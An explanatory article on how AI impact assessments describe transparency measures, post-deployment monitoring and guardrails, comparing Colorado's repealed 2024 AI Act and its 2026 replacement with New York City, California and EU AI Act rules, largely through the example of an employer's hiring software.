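# Transparency, monitoring and guardrails in AI impact assessments

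## What an AI impact assessment describes, and who writes it

An AI impact assessment is a written analysis of whom an AI system may affect, how it may affect them, and what the organisation responsible will do about it. The organisation writes it before putting the system to use and updates it afterwards. Laws and policies in several jurisdictions require one for systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, hospital beds or welfare payments. Such laws often call these systems "high-risk". The assessment usually covers the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the harms the organisation foresees. It also describes what the organisation will tell people about the system after launch, how it will monitor the system, and how it will limit the damage when the system goes wrong.

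Writing the document is one step in a longer process. In May 2025, the international standards body ISO published voluntary guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, with separate clauses on timing, responsibilities, approval, and monitoring and review.

An AI impact assessment has a narrower and more local subject than a test, an audit or a certificate. If an employer buys software to rank job applications, the assessment covers that employer, its vacancies and its applicants. The supplier tests the software before release, for example by running it on old applications and counting the errors. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such tests happen mostly in controlled settings, which cannot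 reproduce the variety of real use. In an audit, an examiner compares the system with a set standard. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as concerned with outcomes and mostly carried out after launch, and groups impact assessments with the tools that organisations use internally to govern themselves. Whoever issues a certificate or conformity mark vouches that a product meets listed requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier itself affixes the CE marking to indicate conformity, according to the definitions in *Article 3* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. An impact assessment may cite the test results and the mark, but a good score on old applications does not show whether recruiters will read past the top ten names.

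Impact assessments were in use long before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major actions. Clarke (2009), in a history of privacy impact assessment, traces the practice to these statements and to the technology assessments that an office of the US Congress produced from 1972 to 1995. Clarke also records that people affected by large projects grew cynical, because if the law required only a statement, a project could win approval without reducing its harms. Practitioners responded by shifting the emphasis from the statement to the process around it, including consultation, publication and review. Privacy impact assessment matured between 1995 and 2005, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later made a data protection version compulsory for high-risk processing. In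 *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied the model to automated decisions by public agencies. They wanted agencies to publish their assessments before acquiring a system, take public comments, allow challenges and renew the assessments over time. They argued that data protection assessments fell short because the public does not see them and outside researchers have no built-in right to review them.

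### Provider and deployer

Two organisations, the provider and the deployer, usually hold the knowledge that an assessment needs. The provider, called the "developer" in US laws, develops the system or supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Under the EU definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a firm that puts its own name on a system is a provider even if someone else built the system for it. A bank that builds a model for its own lending is both provider and deployer.

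The provider knows the model, the training data and the tests, while the deployer knows the cases, the staff and the complaints but often cannot look inside the model. Rao and colleagues heard about this gap from both sides in three workshops in 2025, with over 250 participants in total, and found it again in a review of 87 papers. Developers learn how customers use a model only if a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Even a company willing to share its activity logs may be legally unable to do so without consent, because the logs may contain personal data. Deployers can also miss some of their own staff's AI use, since staff may put work questions to an AI service through a personal account.

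*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for AI output that carries visible evidence, lists decisions that only the deployer can make, whatever the output format. These include which decisions the system may inform, which outputs need human review and by whom, and what happens to outputs that the system labels uncertain. According to the paper, a deployer that leaves these open has adopted "a record format, not a governance arrangement".

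Whoever writes the assessment also chooses what goes into it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, regard this as an inherent weakness of documentation. Developers do most of the documenting, so they select which features and consequences to record. The law can also hold a company liable for dangers it knew about, which gives the company a reason not to look for them. An employer that assesses its own hiring arguably has the same incentive.

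### Transparency measures, monitoring and guardrails

Transparency measures are what an organisation discloses about a system, to whom and when. The employer might state in the job advertisement that software ranks applications, which gives applicants notice before a decision and a chance to ask to be assessed another way. An explanation after the decision gives a rejected applicant the reasons in their case, so that they can spot a mistake. A public register lists the systems an organisation uses, and it reaches journalists, researchers and people who do not yet know that a system affects them. A report to a regulator can contain details that the organisation would not publish, such as test results or an account of a serious failure.

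None of these disclosures can replace the others. An employer could report faithfully to a regulator for years while its applicants learned nothing. Metcalf and colleagues argue that "who must report to whom is as important as what gets reported". A regulator can demand changes from a company, but it may gradually start to favour the company's priorities unless the public can see the documents and contest them, typically in court.

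Post-deployment monitoring is the planned collection and review of evidence on how a system behaves and whom it affects once it is in use. Each month, the employer might compare the shares of older and younger applicants who reach an interview. The employer can learn different things from inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the applications, where a sudden rise in applicants from abroad shows up first. Outputs are the rankings. Outcomes are what happens afterwards, such as whether the people hired did the job well. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the rankings were right, but they arrive last. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the correct answers needed for checking are often delayed, costly or unavailable. In hiring, some are never available, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

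Complaints can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, but they come from a skewed sample. One workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and people who have never heard of a reporting channel will not use it. Incidents are single events that cause harm or nearly do, such as a fault that discards a day's job applications. An employer that monitors only the software's inputs and outputs may see steady figures while the software keeps making the same wrong decisions.

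Guardrails are arrangements that prevent or limit harm while a system is in use; Colorado's law called them "user safeguards". The employer might require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. Such human review works case by case, and it depends on the reviewer having the competence, time and authority to overrule the software. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of what they are supposed to check. A limit on use excludes whole classes of cases in advance, such as internal promotions. An appeal lets a rejected applicant reopen the decision, but it helps only those who know that software played a part and have the energy to object, so it depends on a transparency measure. Suspension takes the system out of use for everyone, and people must then read the applications themselves. An employer that has dismissed its screening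 staff may therefore be unable to suspend the system in practice.

### Why the launch-day version goes out of date

Even a careful assessment that the employer completes in January may describe a system that no longer exists by September.

One cause is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how its inputs relate to outcomes, that can make earlier test results invalid. If a large competitor closes, a different mix of people applies, and a simple comparison of new applications with earlier ones will reveal the change. If the job moves from telephone sales to online sales, the applications may look the same even though the qualities that once predicted success no longer do, and only outcomes will reveal that change.

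New uses are another cause. If a manager starts consulting the rankings for promotions, the software also affects existing employees, whom the January document did not cover. Staff behaviour can change too. Recruiters who read every application in the first month may be skimming everything below the top ten by the ninth month, which removes the main guardrail even though the software is unchanged. A participant in the NIST workshops spoke of "interpretive drift", meaning that people change their behaviour through using a system, and asked how anyone could document it. Such human factors took up a larger share of what participants told Rao and colleagues than of the published literature.

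Participants also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid software releases and to check that a new feature fits the organisation's policy before it goes live. Some changes are large enough that the law requires a new assessment (the EU term is "substantial modification"), but many smaller ones arrive as routine updates.

The January document can still be useful in September. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, describes post-deployment assessment as a comparison of real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. This requires the earlier analysis to contain predictions. If the employer wrote in January that the software would leave the share of older interviewees unchanged, the September figures can show that this was wrong, but there is nothing to compare them with if it wrote only that the risk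 of age bias was "low".

### When a description commits anyone

An organisation can describe all these arrangements well and carry out none of them. The question of when a description commits anyone to act came up in environmental law decades ago, in a dispute over a ski resort.

The US Forest Service prepared an impact statement of almost 150 pages for a ski resort at Sandy Butte, in Washington State, which at its largest would have had 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. The statement predicted that wood smoke from new buildings on private land would damage the valley's air. It listed remedies, such as restricting fireplaces and wood stoves, but most of these were for the county to adopt, and the Forest Service described its own proposed steps as merely conceptual. An appeals court found this inadequate, holding that the 1969 Act required agencies to mitigate harm and therefore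 to set out a detailed plan for doing so. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail to allow a fair evaluation of the consequences, but need not adopt a plan, because the Act prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. The Court interpreted the Act the same way in a 2025 case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the Court calling the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

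In the 1989 ruling, the Forest Service had no authority over fireplaces on private land, and the Court thought it incongruous to bar the agency from acting until local government had decided what to do. A deployer is in a similar position when only the supplier can repair the model. The resort's developer still faced limits, because the Forest Service used the permit to impose controls on construction and operation. In that case the impact statement informed the decision to grant the permit, and the permit made the controls binding.

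AI rules can similarly combine duties to describe a system with duties to act. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) lists the duties of deployers under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which include monitoring a system and suspending it if necessary. The duty to write an assessment is in Article 27.

Apart from the law, the wording itself may be too loose for anyone to carry out, or to break. "The company will monitor the software for bias and take appropriate action" is compatible with almost any conduct. A description becomes operational when it contains five marks: a measure, a trigger, a named owner, an action and a record. A trigger is a stated event or measured value that obliges someone to act. With invented figures, the employer's promise might become:

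| Mark | What it settles | The hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the employer counts | Each month, the share of applicants over 50 who reach interview, divided by the share of younger applicants who do |
| Trigger | When someone must act | A ratio below 0.8 for two months running |
| Named owner | Who must act | The head of recruitment, who has authority to switch the ranking off |
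| Action | What the owner must do, and by when | Switch it off within two working days, have recruiters read every application, and find the cause |
| Record | What an outsider can check later | A dated log of the monthly figures, the switch-off and the reasons for any restart |

The five marks are a yardstick rather than a legal test, but practitioners have been asking for much the same things. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, asked who could act on a finding, and said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) similarly describes monitoring in terms of measurable indicators, alert thresholds, escalation paths, responsible staff and automatic logs. The action may have to include changing or withdrawing a failing system. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI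 Governance* (2026) counts the capacity to do this, and to preserve evidence, as part of accountability. Leaving out even one mark weakens monitoring. If nobody is responsible for a warning, it may go unread, and if there is no record, an outsider cannot tell whether the system ran without problems or nobody checked.

Precise measures also carry risks. Rao and colleagues report worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people work to satisfy it, and about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful. An employer could keep its ratio above 0.8 by interviewing older applicants with no intention of hiring them. At a small firm with a dozen applicants a month, the ratio would fluctuate by chance. So the marks cannot show that the employer chose the right measure or a sensible threshold, and somebody has to revisit both.

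They also do not supply an enforcer. The employer in the table could ignore a ratio of 0.6 for a year. The log would show this, but only a regulator, court or customer with the power to demand the log could see it.

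## Colorado: the required descriptions and their repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 *Senate Bill 24-205*, usually called the Colorado AI Act, required deployers of high-risk systems to write impact assessments and gave the attorney general the power to demand them. The assessments had to describe, among other things, transparency measures and post-deployment monitoring. No deployer ever had to write one, because the legislature postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law that doesn't require assessments.

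The Act applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about a Colorado resident's education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic.

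### What an assessment had to contain

Section 6-1-1703(3) listed seven items:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
2. an analysis of any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, with the steps taken to reduce it
3. the categories of data that the system processes, and the outputs it produces
4. the categories of data that the deployer used to customise the system, if it did so
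5. any metrics used to evaluate the system's performance and known limitations
6. a description of transparency measures
7. a description of post-deployment monitoring and user safeguards

A deployer had to provide the required descriptions only as far as the information was "reasonably known by or available to" it. An employer could therefore leave gaps if its supplier didn't share information about testing. To reduce such gaps, the Act required suppliers to document how they had evaluated the system and how a person should monitor it in use, although they could withhold trade secrets.

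Only the item on discrimination risk demanded an analysis. For transparency and monitoring, a description was enough.

### The wording on transparency

The item on transparency required "a description of any transparency measures taken" concerning the system. Deployers had to record their measures under this item, while any duty to inform people came from other parts of the Act. The word "any" allowed for there being none, and "taken" pointed to measures already in place, so a promise to publish something later would arguably not have counted. The legislature did not define "transparency measures", so each deployer had to decide whether the phrase covered only notices to individuals or also public registers and reports to regulators.

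The item also included measures to disclose to a consumer that the system is in use "when" it is in use. "Consumer" meant a Colorado resident, so the employer with the hiring software could have left its applicants from Wyoming out of the description. The word "when" suggests a notice that reaches people while the software is processing their case, which a line in an annual report would not do.

The employer might have satisfied the whole item with an entry like this invented one: "Every job advertisement states that software ranks applications. We email rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision and the part the ranking played in it. Our careers page lists the software and the data it uses." This entry does not show whether the statement appears at the top of the advertisement or below the legal notices, or whether applicants understand it, and the Act did not require the employer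 to find out.

### The wording on monitoring and safeguards

A deployer had to describe "the post-deployment monitoring and user safeguards provided" concerning the system. The legislature wrote "the" here, where it had written "any" for transparency. This wording presupposes that some monitoring exists, so a deployer with none would have had trouble completing the item truthfully. The Act didn't specify what to monitor, how much or how often, so an employer could have described a yearly check that the software was still running as monitoring.

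"User safeguards" is harder to interpret, because the Act defined consumers, deployers and developers but not users. In ordinary speech the user of hiring software is the recruiter, and safeguards for recruiters would be things like training or an on-screen warning that a ranking is uncertain. If "user" meant the person affected by the decision, the safeguards would be appeals and human review. A careful deployer would have described both. The word "provided" does not specify who must provide the safeguards, so those built in by the supplier could count too.

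The description had to include "the oversight, use, and learning process established by the deployer". This wording requires something of the deployer itself, since a process run only by the supplier would not fit it. "Oversight" presumably refers to who supervises the system, and "use" to the rules for staff who work with it. "Learning" could mean that the organisation learns from its mistakes, or that the software keeps adjusting itself to new data, which is how the Act used the word elsewhere. The description would cover staff meetings under the first reading and retraining schedules under the second.

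This process existed "to address issues arising from the deployment". "Issues" is broader than discrimination and would include a fault that discards a day's applications. But the Act set no deadline for addressing an issue and did not say what addressing it involved.

On the face of the text, both of the following invented entries would pass. In the first, the employer writes that its personnel department "regularly reviews the software's performance and resolves concerns through an established process". In the second, it commits the head of recruitment to switch the ranking off if the interview ratio for older applicants stays below 0.8 for two months. The wording on monitoring required neither a trigger nor a particular action, and the item on metrics required only whatever metrics the deployer used. The requirements for a named owner and a record came from neighbouring provisions on risk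 management and retention. The attorney general could have closed these gaps through rules on the content of assessments, which the Act allowed, but the repeal came before any such rule applied to anyone.

### The duties around the document

The assessment was one of several duties, some of which were stricter. A deployer had to renew it at least once a year, and also within 90 days after a major change to the system became available. A renewal after a major change, unlike a yearly one, had to state how closely the deployer's actual use had matched the uses the supplier intended. In a yearly renewal, an employer that had moved from ranking applicants to ranking staff for promotion would have disclosed this only under the item on purpose and use.

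Separately from the impact assessment, which required only descriptions, each deployer had to review every high-risk system once a year to check that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The Act did not prescribe a method for this review. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme that specified the principles, processes and personnel for finding and reducing risks of discrimination.

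Before a decision, the deployer was to tell the people affected that the system was in use and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. If the decision went against them, the deployer was to give them the principal reasons, the degree to which the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. They could correct wrong data. They could also appeal, with human review where technically feasible, unless delay might endanger someone's life or safety.

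The Act required deployers to tell the public much less. Each had to post a website statement summarising the types of high-risk system it used, how it managed the risk of discrimination, and what information it collected. The assessment itself would have stayed private, the same defect that Reisman and colleagues found in data protection assessments. A deployer had to keep every version, with the related records, for at least three years after it last used the system, and the attorney general could require it to hand them over within 90 days. Whatever the attorney general received was exempt from the state's open records law.

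Small deployers were exempt from the assessment, the risk programme and the website statement, but not from the notices or the duty of care. To qualify, an organisation had to have fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, not train the system on its own data, and keep to the uses the supplier had disclosed. It also had to make any comparable assessment from the supplier available to consumers. Oddly, this meant that an applicant might have been able to read an impact assessment at a firm of 30 people but not at one of 3,000.

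The Act imposed a general duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued, a deployer that had complied with its section of the Act and any rules would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general would have to overcome. This gave companies a practical reason to complete their assessments, though perhaps more to prepare for a lawsuit than to protect applicants. The Act also offered a defence to a company that found and cured its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, if it followed a recognised risk framework. This defence partly addressed the concern of Metcalf and colleagues that liability for known dangers discourages companies from looking for them, but the duty to report discoveries to the attorney general gave companies a reason not to look.

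### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The Act was due to start on February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it while expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to try again, but legislators only postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

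In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court. EPIC reports that the suit mainly targeted the requirements on algorithmic discrimination and relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case as a party. The Trump administration was already campaigning against state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that an executive order had the same aim.

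On April 27, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the litigation, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer. On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Braidwood (2026) writes in *Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* that the original Act "never took effect".

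The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. In May, EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the claims in xAI's lawsuit moot, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could still delay the law's start. By November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's main association, was treating January 1 as the deadline.

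### What the new law drops and keeps

The 2026 law covers "automated decision-making technology", which includes any technology that turns personal data into a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The law's duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
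| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes, with a presumption for those who complied | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment, including monitoring and safeguards | Yearly, and after major changes | Dropped |
| Yearly discrimination review | Yes | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general on discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
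| Website statement on systems and risks | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | To the individual, with a description of the system | Kept in shorter form; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Disclosure after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data and sources | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role, and how to ask for more |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
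| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Supplier's documentation | Yes | Kept, with notice of material updates |
| Deployer's records | Three years after the last use of the system | Three years after each decision |
| Exemption for small deployers | From the assessment, risk programme and website statement | None |

Monitoring remains in the 2026 law's requirement that suppliers give deployers instructions for "appropriate use, monitoring, and meaningful human review", but the law does not oblige deployers to monitor anything. An employer could receive a thorough monitoring manual and comply without using it. The employer would still have some reason to read it, because Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law applies to decisions that software influences. The 2026 law divides fault between supplier and deployer, and voids contract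 terms that would shift a company's own liability for discrimination onto the other party.

The 2026 law defines one guardrail, human review, better than the repealed 2024 Act, which promised it without describing it. The reviewer must now be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output, and know enough about the system's limits and main factors. These requirements are close to the competence and authority on which human review depends. The weak point is the condition that review be "commercially reasonable", since an employer with 20,000 rejected applicants will say that it is not.

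Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as under the 2024 Act. If a violation seems fixable, he must first give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of the new work, assuming the attorney general's department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Where the rules stand

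The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. His office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, and set a public hearing for October 26, according to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A revised draft followed on October 6. At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes to the draft, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

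The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore some of what the legislature had cut. The 2026 law does not expressly require a deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the draft would. The deployer could not just cite "internal standards or policies" and would have to give specific reasons, such as the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a score was among the principal reasons, the deployer would have to disclose it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who must pay a larger deposit learns that the landlord's software rated the likelihood of property damage at 82 out of 100.

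The draft is less strict about monitoring. Suppliers "should" specify methods, including, as appropriate, the analysis of aggregate data and the review of individual outputs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains that the aim is to give deployers enough information to use and evaluate the software. Such rules can improve the instructions, but they do not create a duty to monitor.

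Much of the argument has been about when software "materially influences" a decision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the attorney general's office proposed two possible standards and asked the public to choose between them. The October draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

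In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software falls under the presumption because the software was right. That is a fair point about individual cases, but the alternative is to let each deployer decide whether its own software influenced the decision, and recruiters who approve a ranking without scrutiny will usually believe that they used their judgement.

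### The dispute over burden

When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he published a letter objecting that it created a complex compliance regime for developers and deployers, and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. He also argued that discrimination law generally prohibits intentional conduct, while the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked legislators to reconsider the Act before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk counts the risk programmes, assessments and duty of care among the Act's most controversial elements, and the new law removed all three.

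Industry continued to complain after the repeal. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, supports the aims of consumer protection and transparency but warns that the new law's broad wording "could chill AI innovation in Colorado", disrupt routine hiring and business, and leave companies with different rules in each state. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In place of a delay, the attorney general's office had offered only a statement that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber also says that companies cannot feasibly name every source of personal data, because suppliers buy from brokers who buy from other brokers.

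EPIC objects that the repeal removed "many important safety and testing requirements", including the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It adds that many industries likely to use such software are exempt from what remains, and that Coloradans cannot sue. In October it welcomed the draft rules as a positive step, but EPIC and two other consumer groups told the attorney general that deployers could still use parts of them to evade responsibility.

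Neither side has measured the effects it predicts. Nobody knows what an assessment would have cost, because nobody wrote one under the Act, and Crenshaw complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs even for the narrower law. The Act would have reduced the work by letting one assessment cover a group of comparable systems and by accepting an assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar. The document alone would therefore probably have been less of a burden than critics feared. That conclusion does not extend to the open-ended duty of care, because a company could not have known in advance what would satisfy it if the presumption failed.

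The benefits are no better documented, and EPIC's phrase "testing requirements" overstates what the assessment involved, since deployers had to report only whatever metrics they already used. Its protective value depended on the yearly discrimination review and the attorney general's power to demand the file. Losing these matters because notices cannot replace them. A 58-year-old applicant who learns that software ranked her low, and why, still cannot tell whether it ranks most applicants her age low. Finding that out requires comparing age groups, and from January 2027 Colorado's AI law will not require deployers to do so.

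### What happened to notices in New York City

The new law relies on notices, and the closest evidence on how well notice requirements work comes from hiring in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

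For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). Most of the other employers may have broken no rule. Some will not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts neither document is exempt or is ignoring the law, which is the problem the paper is named after.

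The regulator did little better than the students. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department in charge, which had relied mainly on complaints. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing a notice duty, because candidates who never received a notice seldom know that one was due.

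New York's law covers only employment, so the figures do not transfer directly to Colorado's broader law. They do suggest that who decides whether a tool is covered may matter more than how the notice is worded. Colorado's draft presumption would put the burden of explanation on the deployer, while New York lets the employer judge first whether its tool is covered. If the attorney general drops the presumption, as the Chamber wants, Colorado will move closer to New York's position, and it will have less than half of one additional staff position for checking compliance.

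### What state law still requires

Several states still require written assessments under their privacy laws. Colorado's Privacy Act requires a data protection assessment for profiling that creates a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. But the act does not protect people as job applicants or employees, so it does not cover the hiring software.

California's privacy law goes further and does cover job applicants. Under regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026, a business must complete a risk assessment before it starts activities such as selling personal information, processing sensitive information, or using automated technology for a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or health care.

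The assessment must state the specific purpose of the processing, not a generic one such as "to improve our services". It must cover the categories of information, how the business will collect and keep that information, roughly how many people it concerns, and what the business will tell them. For automated decisions, the business must also explain the system's logic and how it will use the output. The assessment must describe the benefits and the possible harms to consumers, including discrimination, and the safeguards the business plans to adopt. These may be technical, such as encryption and access controls, or organisational, such as policies and training to ensure that the system works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business must record whether it will go ahead and who reviewed and approved the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing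 if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. Colorado never required as much of the assessment itself.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities already under way when the regulations took effect, it has until December 31, 2027 to complete the assessment. It must keep each assessment for as long as the activity continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer. By April 1, 2028, businesses must send the state's privacy agency summary information on their assessments from the first two years, with an attestation from a senior manager. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full text with 30 days' notice. The public has no right to see it, as was also the case under Colorado's repealed Act.

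California's list has no item like Colorado's on post-deployment monitoring. A business could describe its safeguards in 2027 and, if nothing material changed, leave the description unchanged until 2030. The regulations also exclude many deployers. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the regulations bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The provisions on automated decisions apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not cover software that ranks candidates if the recruiter understands the ranking, reviews it with the other relevant information and has authority to decide differently.

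Suppose the employer with the hiring software is large enough for California's law to apply, and its recruiters read the applications but the software's ranking still affects whom they invite. Colorado requires the employer to notify applicants but not to assess anything. California does not require it to assess the software either, unless another trigger applies, such as sensitive data.

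## The European Union: the deployer's assessment and the duty to monitor

Colorado's repealed Act addressed monitoring only by requiring the impact assessment to describe it. The EU's AI Act separates monitoring from the assessment. Article 26 requires every deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it in use. Article 27 requires some of those deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using it, but the FRIA has no item on routine monitoring.

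Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both articles to December 2, 2027 for the kinds of system that need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what the amendment added and deleted.

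### Which deployers owe an assessment

Article 27 concerns the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, welfare benefits and policing. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use any system on the list, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Other private firms must carry one out only when they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life or health insurance.

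An ordinary company that uses hiring software is therefore exempt from the FRIA, but a town council that used the same software to fill its own vacancies would have to carry one out, even though the software would rank applicants in the same way.

It is less clear which private organisations provide public services. A charity that runs a school for the state presumably does, while a landlord with a few subsidised flats may or may not. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the European Commission for guidelines on this point. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), objects more broadly to the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The objection to scope is strong for hiring, where an applicant's risk depends on the software and the recruiters and hardly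 at all on who owns the employer. One argument for the current scope is that people can rarely go elsewhere when a public office decides about them, whereas a rejected job applicant can try another company.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements. The council would have to set out:

1. the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
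2. the period of use and how often it will use the system
3. the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the supplier's information
5. how it will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use
6. the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including arrangements for internal governance and complaints

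The first element ties the assessment to the supplier's stated purpose. If the supplier sells the software for ranking outside applicants, the council cannot claim that ranking its own staff for promotion is in line with that purpose. The second element had no counterpart in Colorado's list. It matters because software that ranks applicants for three vacancies a year can do less harm than software that runs every day.

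Under the third and fourth elements, the council must identify the groups and then the specific risks to each. "There is a risk of bias" should not be enough, but "applicants over 50 may score lower because the software discounts older qualifications" is specific. The harm may concern any fundamental right, including privacy, whereas the analysis that Colorado required covered only discrimination.

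The sixth element comes closest to a plan. It includes an action, one of the five marks of an operational description, and the governance arrangements should supply a second, a named owner. It does not require the other three, which are a measure, a trigger and a record. The council must explain what it will do if older applicants are losing out, but it does not have to explain how it would find out.

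Notices are missing from the list as well. Both subjects appear in Article 26 instead, as duties to act:

| Subject | What the FRIA must describe (Article 27) | What a deployer must do (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to affected people | No item | Tell them that they are subject to the system |
| Routine monitoring | No item | Monitor on the basis of the supplier's instructions |
| Human oversight | How the deployer will implement it | Assign competent people with authority and support |
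| Response to harm | Measures and internal governance | Inform the supplier and the regulator, and suspend use |
| Complaints | The arrangements for them | No duty |
| Records | No item | Keep the system's logs for at least six months |

The council must describe in its FRIA how applicants can complain to it, but a private employer using the same software owes no FRIA and has no duty under Article 26 to receive complaints. The employer's applicants could still complain to the regulator.

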